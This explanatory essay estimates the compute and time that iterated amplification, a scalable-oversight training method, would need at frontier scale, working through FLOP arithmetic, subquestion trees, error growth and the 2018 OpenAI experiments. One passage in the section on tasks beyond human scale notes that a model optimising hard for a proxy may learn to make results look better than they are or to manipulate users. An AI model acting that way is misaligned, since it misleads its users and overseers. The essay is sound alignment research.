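# The compute and time that iterated amplification would need to reach frontier capability

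## How iterated amplification trains a model and where it spends compute

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model on questions that no person can answer, or even grade, unaided. A person working with several copies of the current model produces a better answer than the model could give alone. Training then adjusts the model to give that better answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in detail in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small algorithmic puzzles. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) still lists it among the candidate protocols for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that the supervisor cannot judge directly. No one has run it at the scale of the most capable current models,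 so any figure for the compute or time it would need at that scale is an estimate.

### One question, one round

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city that wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. They write H for the human expert and X for the model in training. H splits the question into subquestions, because asking X directly would get something like a snap judgment. The subquestions are how useful each design is, what each costs in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion. H then uses the answers to settle the original question, which also takes some value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable.

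That step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to give H's final answer when asked the original question. They leave the subquestions out of the training data, so X learns to produce in one call what H and several copies of X produced together. Each round consists of one amplification step and one distillation step.

In the next round, H can ask the improved X harder subquestions. For example, answering "What does each design cost in total?" requires working out construction, maintenance, disruption during the works, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. If X has already learned from answers that H assembled from those pieces, H can get the total with one call instead of several. Each round therefore needs only one level of splitting, so the method avoids running a tree of subquestions that would grow exponentially with depth.

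The split need not be a good one, because Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help at all. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them. This is a lenient condition for feasibility, but running ten copies for a 10% improvement uses a lot of compute, and training may need many improvements of that size.

A human, H, would be the bottleneck if they had to split every training question and combine the answers, so the 2018 design includes a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run continuously and in parallel. H answers some questions with X's help while the system records each subquestion and final answer. H′ trains on those records. H′ also takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions. X trains on the results. H′ has to learn only how to split questions and combine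 answers, which the designers expected to take far less data than learning whole tasks. Because the four processes overlap, the division of training into rounds is partly arbitrary.

The training target can also be a score. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would use the amplified system to define a reward that X would learn to maximise. The amplified system would then grade X's answers and would not need to write its own.

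### Tasks beyond human scale

Iterated amplification exists because some tasks lack a good training signal. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can demonstrate or judge image labelling and driving. But a single person can't demonstrate or judge how to set economic policy or secure a large computer network. Developers could in principle wait for the outcomes, but the long-term results of a transit system, for example, take about ten years to appear. They usually train on a proxy instead, such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for a proxy may learn to make results look better than they are or to manipulate users.

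Iterated amplification makes up for the missing training signal by assuming that people can divide a large task into smaller ones and can do the smallest ones themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates both assumptions with network security. A person who cannot defend a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person can also handle the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, training signals for small tasks can be combined into signals for large ones.

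This makes it hard to compare the compute needs of amplification and ordinary training fairly. Equal capability is easiest to define on tasks with an automatic check, but ordinary training can use that check directly, so those tasks don't need amplification. On other tasks, ordinary training has to rely on human judgment or a proxy, and it might not reach the same result with any amount of compute.

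The ideal behind the procedure is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that replies to every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. This is useful only if each copy answers the questions they can manage and passes down smaller ones. If they all forward a question unchanged, no one ever answers it. Nobody can run HCH, but if training goes well, X will approximate its answers within the limits of what a network of X's size can learn.

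### Counting the arithmetic

Estimates of training compute count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers inside a model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Two rules of thumb are enough for nearly all the calculations that follow.

- Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.
- Generating text costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

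*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts the FLOP per token from the matrix multiplications that make up almost all of a language model's arithmetic. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on the parameters and on each layer's inputs. The second result lets the calculation continue into earlier layers. Each of these two computations takes another 2 FLOP per parameter, so training takes 6 in total. Generating text and reading a prompt need only the forward pass, so a token the model reads takes about as much compute as one it writes.

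The rules leave out attention, the operation that compares each token with the others in the text. In training, the ratio of attention's arithmetic to the rest is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values the network carries for each token). For a model about 8,000 wide, attention matches the rest of the arithmetic only at around 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a fraction of the network, only the parameters active for that token count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the training rule against a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed method 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Uncertainty about the number of rounds, or about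 how many copies of X each answer takes, is far larger.

The ordinary route to a capable model has two main phases. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete attempts at tasks, known as rollouts. Each rollout is scored, and the parameters are updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the outcome-based version, the score depends on whether the final result passes a check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is correct. Generating rollouts takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token before any learning happens. Because the ordinary route also uses compute to generate text, the extra compute attributed to amplification should include only the text it generates beyond that amount.

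### The cost ledger

The compute bill for iterated amplification has one fixed entry and two that recur. The fixed entry, S, is the starting model. Christiano and colleagues began with an X that answered at random, but an attempt at frontier scale would presumably begin with a pretrained language model, since X has to understand the questions. Each round then adds the cost of generating targets, G, and the cost of learning from them, L. Over R rounds:

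total compute = S + (G₁ + L₁) + (G₂ + L₂) + … + (G_R + L_R)

G is the number of targets, times the compute X uses for one direct answer, times the amplification factor, which is the compute of an amplified answer divided by that of a direct one. L is 6 FLOP per parameter per target token, times the number of training passes over the targets. The compute used to train and run H′ should be counted in G. A FLOP count excludes H's hours, although they could be a serious expense at frontier scale.

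An example with invented numbers shows how the entries relate. Suppose X has 100 billion active parameters and writes answers of 1,000 tokens, and ignore the short text of the questions. A direct answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. For an amplified answer, five copies of X write 1,000 tokens each, then one more call, standing in for H, reads those 5,000 tokens and writes a final 1,000. That makes 11,000 tokens, or 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the amplification factor is 11. Counting only calls would give 6, because it leaves out the 5,000 tokens that the final call reads. Training once on the final answer takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so generating the target takes nearly four times as much compute as learning from it. If the developers make ten passes over each target, learning takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and generation takes a little over a third as much. The number of times training reuses a target can therefore matter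 as much as the number of copies of X used to produce it.

Erben and colleagues recommend that counts of training compute include any computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state. Amplified answers fit that description. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same guidelines let developers leave out the compute that trained a parent model used in distillation. In iterated amplification, the parent is the model from the previous round, so if each round trains a fresh network, that exemption would remove most of the method's compute from the total. An estimate of the compute the method needs must therefore include every round.

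The total time after the starting model is ready is the sum of the rounds' durations, minus any overlap between them. A computation's duration is its FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the developers achieve. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60% for language-model training. More chips can shorten a round, but each round still depends on the one before it, because its targets have to come from the model that the previous round produced. Overlapping the work reduces the delay somewhat. In the 2018 experiments, one machine generated new targets while another trained X on earlier ones.

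### A goal of 10%

After training, X answers in a single call and takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. Any extra compute or time the scheme needs therefore goes into training. In an early summary of the scheme, Ajeya Cotra thought it reasonable to expect the trained model to be competitive in the resources it uses at run time, but left open how much time and resources training would take.

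Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) separates three ways in which a safer AI system might lose out to its rivals: it might perform worse, cost more, or arrive later. Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decent on arrival date and weaker on the other two. Christiano replied in the comments that the method was aiming to match the alternatives on both cost and performance, "say to within overhead of 10%". This was a design goal, and he offered no measurement to support it. He left open whether it was possible, though he thought the overhead would look small if running the reward function took little compute compared with training the model. He also wrote that the best implementation at the time "would neither be competitive nor scalably aligned", meaning that its alignment would not hold up as the model grew more capable.

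A 10% overhead is a tight budget. If the ordinary route to some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, it leaves 10²⁵ for everything that amplification adds, across all its rounds. Christiano preferred a single figure of this kind because developers can usually trade performance against cost, so worse performance can be expressed as higher cost. Kokotajlo objected that the exchange rate varies too much with circumstances for one number to be enough. Christiano thought the measure worked best for small changes, since nobody has a clear idea of what a technology would look like with a thousand times the spending. A developer could weigh up an overhead of 10% or 50%, but a thousandfold overhead would mostly indicate that the method is infeasible in its present form.

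Christiano gave no figure for time. He wrote that the arrival date would depend on how quickly people worked out how to do it, which is more a matter of research progress than of how long a training run lasts. The ledger covers only the length of training runs, so a method could meet the 10% goal on compute and still arrive too late to be useful.

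## How the tree of subquestions grows, and how distillation avoids running it

A 10% overhead is too small to run a full tree of subquestions for every training target. The size of the tree depends on the branching factor, b, which is the number of subquestions each question splits into, and the depth, d, which is the number of levels of subquestions below the original question. Each extra level multiplies the number of model calls by roughly b.

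### The size of a full tree

The top of the tree holds one question, the next level holds b subquestions, the one after that b², and the bottom level b^d. If each question takes one call to the model, the whole tree takes N calls:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying every term by b gives bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1). Subtracting the first sum from this one cancels everything except the two ends, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, and

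N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

For b = 5 and d = 10, answering one question takes N = 12,207,031 calls, 80% of them at the bottom level. Increasing d to 11 would raise the total to 61 million, and increasing it to 15 would raise it to 38 billion.

Trees that people write out by hand are much smaller. For the transit system, Christiano and colleagues write out three levels, with two to four subquestions under most questions. A regular tree with b = 3 and d = 3 takes 40 calls. The number of calls becomes large when the task has to be split into tiny pieces. In OpenAI's network-security example, the smallest piece is a single line of a log file. Splitting a million log lines five ways at each level takes nine levels and 2.4 million calls to reach single lines.

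The hypothetical model from the cost ledger has 100 billion parameters and writes answers of 1,000 tokens. In the ten-level tree, each bottom-level call writes 1,000 tokens, and each higher call reads 5,000 tokens of subanswers and writes another 1,000. The whole tree processes about 24 billion tokens, which takes 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A direct answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the amplification factor is about 24 million. If the ordinary route takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the 10% allowance would cover about 2,000 amplified answers, far too few to train a frontier model on.

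### One level per round

The training loop avoids running the full tree by training X from the bottom level up. Suppose the starting model can already answer the bottom-level questions. The first round teaches X to answer questions one level up, and each later round adds another level. By the tenth round, each call to X replaces a subtree of 2.4 million calls.

Each target therefore takes six calls at every level, five for the subquestions and one to combine the answers. With a million training questions per round, ten rounds take 60 million calls, about as many as five full trees, which would answer only five questions. If the rounds succeed, the developers have a model that answers any question of the same kind in a single call. Using full trees to produce targets for just the million top-level questions would take 12.2 trillion calls, about 200,000 times as many as the ten rounds.

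Counting calls leaves out the compute used for training. With the same invented model, generating the ten million targets takes 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. One training pass over them adds 0.6 × 10²² FLOP, and ten passes add 6 × 10²². With ten passes, the total is about what it takes to run 17 full trees, so the conclusion holds, but most of the compute goes into training.

The saving depends heavily on depth. The table below keeps b = 5 and a million questions per round, with one round for each level.

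| Depth | Calls in one full tree | Calls in all rounds | Full trees for the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 18 million | about 115,000 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 30 million | about 7,700 |
| 10 | 12.2 million | 60 million | about 5 |
| 15 | 38 billion | 90 million | about 0.002 |

For a shallow tree, distillation saves compute only if people will ask the model a great many questions. A developer who wanted a few thousand answers at depth 3 would use less compute by running the trees. At depth 15, all the rounds of distillation together take far fewer calls than a single tree.

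The one-level rule also limits the extra compute needed when questions are split poorly. Suppose a poor way of dividing questions needs 20 levels where a good one needs 10. The full tree grows about ten-million-fold, to 119 trillion calls, while the calls made across all training rounds only double, to 120 million. When critics complained that the tree was inefficient, Christiano replied that it was never meant to be competitive. Its inefficiency affects how many rounds training needs, but he expected the pace of training to depend mostly on how fast the underlying model can learn new things.

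One of those critics worried about problems where work on one branch affects another, as when a scientist's progress on one line of work changes how they should approach the next. In a strict tree, a copy of the model working on one branch cannot see what was found on another. Christiano answered that the copy could rerun the other branch as a subquestion. Just below the top of a ten-level tree, each rerun would add 2.4 million calls, but with a distilled X it adds only one.

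### Dynamic programming and the questions it has to cover

Dynamic programming, a long-established technique in computer science, has the same structure. A program solves each small problem once, stores the answer in a table, and looks it up whenever a larger problem needs it. The Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, are a standard example. A program that finds the 40th by calling itself for the 39th and the 38th, and so on down, makes 331 million calls because it solves the same small cases repeatedly. A program that fills in a table from the smallest case up needs only 39 additions.

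Christiano and colleagues compare iterated amplification to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and describe such systems as dynamic programming with neural networks in place of lookup tables. In iterated amplification, the trained model X replaces the table. AlphaZero searches a few moves ahead, trains a network to predict the result of that search directly, and then uses the network to judge the positions at the end of its next search, so each search in effect reaches further than the last. But AlphaZero also finds out who won each game, which corrects its judgments over time. Iterated amplification has no such outside result, so it can pass a low-level mistake upwards without getting any evidence against it.

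A lookup table also returns exactly what the program stored, whereas X has to generalise. In the worked example, the million top-level questions have five million direct subquestions, but X trained on only a million questions at the subquestion level. Unless many subquestions repeat, X will have seen at most one in five of them before. The saving therefore depends on X learning from a sample how to answer such questions in general.

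That works only if the sample resembles the questions that X will face. Christiano and colleagues explicitly require the training questions to cover the subquestions that come up during amplification, as well as the questions people care about. For the transit system, X must be trained on questions about interest rates, the effects of construction on the landscape, and how long passengers wait, even if the developers only want to compare designs. A gap at one level would make the answers worse at every level above it, because the amplified system would build its targets from answers that X had never learned to give.

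In the 2018 experiments, the designers could arrange this coverage by hand. One task asks for the sum of a function over every six-digit binary string that matches a pattern, in which a wildcard stands for either digit. The decomposition replaces the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results, so a question with six wildcards leads to questions with five, then four, and so on. The designers chose the number of wildcards at random from one to six, which made every level common in training. If they had drawn at random from all 729 patterns, the one with six wildcards would have come up about once in 729 draws. For realistic tasks, nobody has a complete list of the subquestions in advance, and the paper leaves it to the system's designer to construct a suitable mix.

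Coverage takes compute as well. In the worked example, nine-tenths of the training questions come from below the top level. X also has to retain the ability to answer easier questions while it learns to answer harder ones. If each round generated fresh targets for every level reached so far, the ten rounds would take 330 million calls instead of 60 million, the same number as running 27 full trees. Reusing stored targets from earlier rounds would avoid most of the extra calls, but X would still need training passes over those targets.

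### How errors grow

Suppose X gets each subanswer wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the amplified answer is right only if all b subanswers are right. The amplified answer is then right with probability (1 − e)^b. With e = 1% and b = 5, that is 95.1%, so one round of amplification raises the error rate from 1% to 4.9%. If X learns the amplified answers exactly, mistakes included, the error rate rises to 22% after a second round and 72% after a third.

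Errors build up with distillation just as they do in a full tree. For the ten-level tree to give the right answer 99% of the time, each of its 9.8 million bottom-level answers could have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Distillation also adds errors, because X never copies the amplified system perfectly. In the 2018 experiments the effect was mild, with accuracy falling slightly from one depth to the next.

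The assumption that every subanswer must be right is often too strict, because whoever combines the answers can catch some mistakes. In the 2018 task of finding the shortest path through a network, the decomposition gets the first stop on the route from X and then checks that it is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the system returns a question mark instead of a wrong distance. The check takes one lookup, which is much less work than answering the question again, but it requires a fact that the system can look up reliably.

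Errors also matter less when the training target is a score. If the amplified system scores an answer wrongly 1% of the time, the errors shift that answer's average reward by at most 1% of the scale. A model trained to maximise that reward should still avoid answers that usually score very badly, whereas a model trained by imitation may copy bad answers as often as they appear in the data.

### What it costs to ask again

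When the system has no quick way to check an answer, it can ask each subquestion several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts, each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 1%, that is about 0.03%, and the chance that at least one of five subanswers is wrong falls from 4.9% to 0.15%.

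Asking every subquestion m times multiplies the branching factor by m, so the bottom level of a full tree grows by a factor of m^d. With m = 3 and d = 10, that factor is 59,049, and the whole tree grows from 12.2 million calls to 618 billion. With distillation, the repetition applies to one level at a time. Each target takes 16 calls instead of 6, and the ten rounds take 160 million calls instead of 60 million. This is a little under three times as many calls, and the factor stays the same however many levels the tree has.

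Voting has to reduce errors faster than splitting increases them. For a small error rate e, three-way voting followed by a five-way split gives a new error rate of roughly 15e², which is lower than e as long as e is below about 7%. Starting from 1%, errors would nearly disappear after a few rounds if nothing else went wrong. But the vote can also fail, and X can copy its target badly. If these problems add more than about 1.7 percentage points per round, the error rate has no stable level and keeps rising.

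Evans and Schulman (2003) describe the equivalent limit for electronic circuits, which the mathematician John von Neumann had noted earlier. A circuit can run three copies of each computation and combine them with a majority gate, but if the gate fails at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than its inputs. The limit is much stricter in the example here, because each target depends on five votes that can together add at most 1.7 percentage points of error. Each vote can therefore fail no more than about once in 300. This is easy to achieve when the answer is a number, since a program can compare numbers exactly. If the answer is a paragraph of advice, a model has to judge whether two versions agree, and it will sometimes be wrong.

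In 2016 Christiano called the problem of making such a system more dependable "reliability amplification". He proposed that three copies of the model discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. He noted that this is harder than the engineering version of the problem, because if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies may all give different answers. Unless they can recognise one another's good answers, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. Discussion also leaves the copies less time for the problem.

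Each step of this kind makes the system more reliable but less capable, while splitting questions does the reverse. Christiano hoped that the two could be combined so that both improve. Suppose a splitting step adds capability Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a voting step removes capability Δ and divides the error rate by R. His condition for overall progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

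In the example, splitting multiplies the error rate by about 5, and three-way voting at a 1% error rate divides it by about 34. One round of voting therefore makes up for about two rounds of splitting, and the system still gains capability if voting reduces capability by less than those two rounds add. At a 5% error rate, voting divides errors by only about 7 and barely makes up for one round. Developers would need less compute if they kept error rates low from the start, because voting is much less effective once error rates have risen.

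All of this assumes that errors are independent, but copies of the same model often make the same mistake. A 1% error rate could mean that X fails at random on one attempt in a hundred, or that X always fails on one question in a hundred. In the second case, three attempts give the same wrong answer, and the extra compute achieves nothing. Rewording the question or splitting it differently might help, but the overall error rate isn't enough to work out how many attempts that would take.

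### Subtrees that the model cannot learn

The saving from distillation depends on whether X can learn the answers. In the ten-level example, X has to produce in one call an answer that takes the full tree 24 million times as much compute. It can do this only if a shortcut exists and X finds it. Christiano and colleagues allow for this, since X need not reproduce the steps of the decomposition and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. But the five tasks OpenAI chose for testing all have direct algorithmic solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. The experiments therefore tested whether X could find a shortcut where people already knew one existed.

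Wei Dai, who questioned the method in online discussions with Christiano, gave an example where the subtasks look harder than the task. The task is to predict some property of a molecule. An ordinary network can learn to do this from measurements, by finding patterns that link structures to results. A person using amplification would have to split the question into steps. If they know quantum mechanics, one step is to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn than the prediction. If they don't, one step would be to discover quantum mechanics, which is harder still.

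Christiano accepted part of this. He wrote that the full exponential tree would solve the problem easily, but that with distillation steps in between, many subtrees would get stuck because the model could not learn to handle them. He set no limit on the size of the full tree, which he expected to be enormous, but he required that learning the whole set of subtasks not be much harder than learning the original task. He didn't think a person would have to go through quantum mechanics, though. The process could look for whatever structure allows an ordinary model to make the prediction, even an opaque rule that happens to work, and developers would then need a separate argument that the rule was safe.

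Dai suggested a more direct remedy, in which the overseer would train separate models on the measurements and consult them in later rounds. Christiano agreed that this might happen, although he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. A separate predictor could replace a whole subtree with one call. Training it would add little overhead, since the ordinary route also requires learning the same patterns from the same data. Checking it could take a lot of compute, however. Christiano thought that amplification would probably have to reproduce or verify most of the reasoning that such a model does implicitly.

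Dai and Christiano also discussed translation, which a network can learn from pairs of matching sentences without any explicit knowledge of grammar. Dai argued that amplification would need that knowledge, since a person who splits up a sentence has to ask what each phrase means and how the phrases combine. A model might be able to learn to translate from sentence pairs before it could learn enough linguistics to translate this way. Christiano called this a general restriction on the method. The restriction should be weaker for an X that starts as a pretrained language model, because pretraining may already have taught it many of the intermediate skills, though it is less likely to have taught it to simulate molecules.

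If X cannot learn a level, the system has to run that level each time it needs an answer, which means deeper trees between distillations. With k levels per round and a million questions each, the total number of calls is

1 million × (d / k) × (b^(k+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

In the ten-level example, running one level of the tree per round takes 60 million calls, running two takes 155 million, and running five takes 7.8 billion. Running all ten means running the full tree for every target, which takes 12.2 trillion calls. The number of calls would stay manageable if a few levels were hard to distill, but many such levels in a row would make it grow exponentially again.

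The difficulty may also affect only one branch. If X can't learn to answer one of the five subquestions but can answer everything beneath it, the system splits that subquestion once more, and the target takes 11 calls instead of 6. If X can't learn anything in the branch above the bottom level, the system has to run the whole branch, which takes 2.4 million calls for each top-level target, a fifth of the calls in the full tree. If X can't learn the top-level answers themselves, the system has to run the tree whenever someone asks a question, so the method loses the advantage of needing no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

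Whether a branch is learnable can depend on which subquestions the system asks. Another exchange with Dai considered a search for a string of binary digits that passes some test, where each extra digit doubles the number of candidates. Suppose X has learned to search short strings quickly by using a pattern in the first digit. For a string one digit longer, the system fixes the first digit as 0 in one subquestion and 1 in the other. Dai pointed out that the pattern then doesn't help, and each half takes as long as before. Another participant suggested also asking how likely a string that starts a given way is to lead to a solution. X could learn to estimate this, and the system would search the more promising half first. This reduces the average search time but not the worst case.

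Some searches have no shortcut, such as finding a string for which a secure cryptographic function gives a particular output. These don't count against amplification in a comparison of overheads, because ordinary training can't learn them either. Christiano accepted that amplification could fail on any task that reinforcement learning also could not solve. The molecule example is a bigger problem for amplification, because ordinary training can learn to make the prediction.

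### Whether amplification also saves compute

Amplification uses compute, but one commentator, drawing on a conversation with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, argued that it also saves compute, as distillation does. Developers could train the model to imitate people without amplification, but the model would learn more slowly from people's answers than from an amplified system's. The amplified system can produce more and better training data than the model or a person could alone.

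In the worked example, with X trained through nine rounds, the amplified system gets a ten-level answer from six calls. A person working through the same tree alone, at one minute per question, would need about 23 years. Distillation saves that time if the alternative is to produce equally good answers by hand, but the saving is much smaller or absent if developers can get a training signal from an automatic check.

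Amplified answers might also be easier to learn from. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, studied ordinary distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. For generalised linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks, they proved that distillation eventually reaches a good model faster than training without it. They attribute this to an easier optimisation problem, not a better final model. If something similar held for X, it would reduce the compute needed for learning, which is the larger part of the total when training makes many passes. In the invented example, cutting ten passes to five would save 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per target, more than the 2.2 × 10¹⁵ needed to generate one. Their proof gives no such figure for language models, and it uses a fixed teacher, whereas the amplified system changes from round to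 round.

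## What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues measured the extra compute and training needed to learn from a teacher that keeps changing, but only on very small problems. They compared training X on amplified answers to five algorithmic puzzles with training it on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification took about twice the compute per question and modestly more training steps. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a larger model.

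### The five tasks

In each task, X receives a set of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. The table describes the tasks at their largest size.

| Task | Context | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | One fixed way of shuffling 64 items | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | Two runs of half the length, plus one shuffle if k is odd |
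| Sequential assignments | 64 variables, most of them computed from two earlier ones | What is the value of this variable? | Find the values of the two earlier variables, then combine them |
| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to this point's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first stop, then ask for the distance from there |
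| Wildcard search | A value for each six-digit binary string | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results |

A short program, rather than a person, played the role of H and split each question by a fixed rule. H′ learned to imitate the program while the four processes ran in parallel. When H or H′ needed a single fact from the context, such as whether a link joins two points, the system looked it up without calling X, so the lowest-level answers were always correct.

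Training began with contexts of size 8 and worked up to 64. The size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of the amplified answers in its training data. Half of the new contexts had the current size, and the rest had sizes drawn from between 8 and the current size. Supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, so the need for one was not specific to amplification.

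Some of the splits don't produce smaller questions. To find the first stop on a shortest path, the system gets one candidate from X and a second either from X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both candidates are next to the starting point, it uses distance estimates from X to choose between them. The subquestion is the same as the original question, so X improves through repeated comparisons, and the tree has no fixed depth.

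### Permutation powering step by step

Permutation powering has a more regular structure. Think of the context as a list of where one shuffle moves each of 64 cards. Suppose the question is where the card in position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. With invented positions, the system produces a training target as follows:

1. H′ asks where a card in position 5 will be after 6 shuffles. X answers 40.
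2. H′ asks where a card in position 40 will be after 6 shuffles. X answers 22.
3. H′ asks where one shuffle moves a card in position 22. The system looks this up and returns 9.
4. H′ gives 9 as the final answer.

X then trains on the original question and the answer 9, without the intermediate steps. H′ only has to learn how to halve the number of shuffles and carry each answer into the next question, and it never sees the whole context. H′ can't write the second question until X has answered the first, so the calls to X must run one after another.

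H′ needs only lookups to answer questions about two or three shuffles, so it doesn't matter that X initially answers at random. Once X has learned those answers, the amplified system can handle 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. The researchers drew questions equally from all five ranges throughout training. They didn't need to schedule separate rounds, because each range became learnable once X was accurate enough on the one below.

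The full tree for 63 shuffles has only 31 questions, not counting the lookups. A computer could easily run all of it, so this task was more a test of whether the training loop works than of how much compute it saves on a large tree.

### Twice the compute per question

Producing one target took 3 to 10 calls to X and the same number to H′. Christiano and colleagues trained on each target about ten times before discarding it. They estimated that generating a target took about as long as all the training on it, so G and L in the cost ledger were about equal and the computation per question roughly doubled.

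The rules of thumb for FLOP give a somewhat lower figure than the published factor of two. One training use takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so ten uses take about as much as 30. If a call to H′ takes as much as a call to X, generation takes between 6 and 20 forward passes, which adds 20% to 67% to the arithmetic for training. The published factor compares the time spent on each activity, and generation may have used the hardware less efficiently than training did.

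The factor also depends heavily on reuse. If generating a target takes as long as ten training uses, and training uses each target r times, amplification multiplies the computation per question by

1 + 10 / r

That gives 11 if training uses each target once, 2 for ten uses, and 1.1 for a hundred. Meeting Christiano's later goal of a 10% overhead would therefore have taken about a hundred uses of each target in this setup. But X improves during training, so a target generated early may be worse than one generated later.

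The extra training steps increase the compute further. Christiano and colleagues describe the slowdown as modest at worst. If amplification needed 25% more steps, for instance, it would use 2.5 times as much compute as supervised learning in total. The time per training step didn't increase, because a parallel worker on additional hardware generated the targets while X trained.

Training also ran about ten times faster because X encodes the context in one phase and answers questions in another. The system could encode each context once and reuse the result for every question about it, including the subquestions. By the end of training, each context came with 64 or 128 questions. Supervised learning can share contexts between questions too, so amplification's overhead did not necessarily fall tenfold.

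Iterated amplification most clearly reduced the expert's work. The expert (H) handled only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

The experiments were tiny. The main layers of X had roughly 28 million parameters, and each run lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts. By the 6-FLOP rule, training X took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a billionth of the earlier example frontier budget of 10²⁶.

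### Accuracy at greater depth

At every depth, X was less accurate than the amplified system because it never imitated that system perfectly. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because errors in the subanswers caused errors in its own answers.

X also supplies the subanswers for its own targets, so sudden changes in X could make training unstable. The researchers smoothed out these changes by generating targets with a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 batches. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

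X might not trail in every setting. Richard Möhn adapted the 2018 code to study what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he found that X became more reliable than the amplified system training it. One possible reason is that X can't predict random mistakes, so it learns the most common answer. That would not help with mistakes the overseer makes consistently. Möhn's model was small enough to run locally, and he cautioned that the experiments gave few insights.

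### Limits of the factor of two

The programs that stood in for H split questions by simple, known rules. H′ could learn these rules from at most 24,000 examples per task, and correct subanswers generally led to a correct final answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do so. They expected that H′ might need to be a high-quality language model for realistic tasks, which would take much more compute to train and run.

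The questions and answers were also only a few symbols long, so combining two subanswers took almost no reading. In the earlier invented example, reading the subanswers took 5,000 of the 11,000 tokens. The balance between generation and training could be quite different with long outputs.

Each X also had a narrow job. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out that the 2018 experiments trained a fresh model for each task, and that splitting a task mostly produced smaller versions of the same problem. A general-purpose X would have to learn many kinds of subquestion at once. It would also face tasks that, unlike the five puzzles, it can't learn to do in a single call. Their example is multiplying large whole numbers, which a small, simple network can't learn to do even when trained on correct answers.

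Using supervised learning as the baseline made amplification look relatively compute-intensive, because a program supplied the correct answers with almost no compute. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it. The extra compute might be smaller relative to reinforcement learning, which also has to generate answers before it can learn from them, but the experiments didn't test this.

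The doubling also applied to all of training, since X started from random parameters. If a model were already pretrained, doubling the compute for a later stage that takes 5% of the ordinary budget would add only 5% to the total, provided that the number of training steps stayed the same.

### Larger and later tests

In mid-2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method. OpenAI then tried a version of it on a much harder task, summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They described this as a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program splits up the task.

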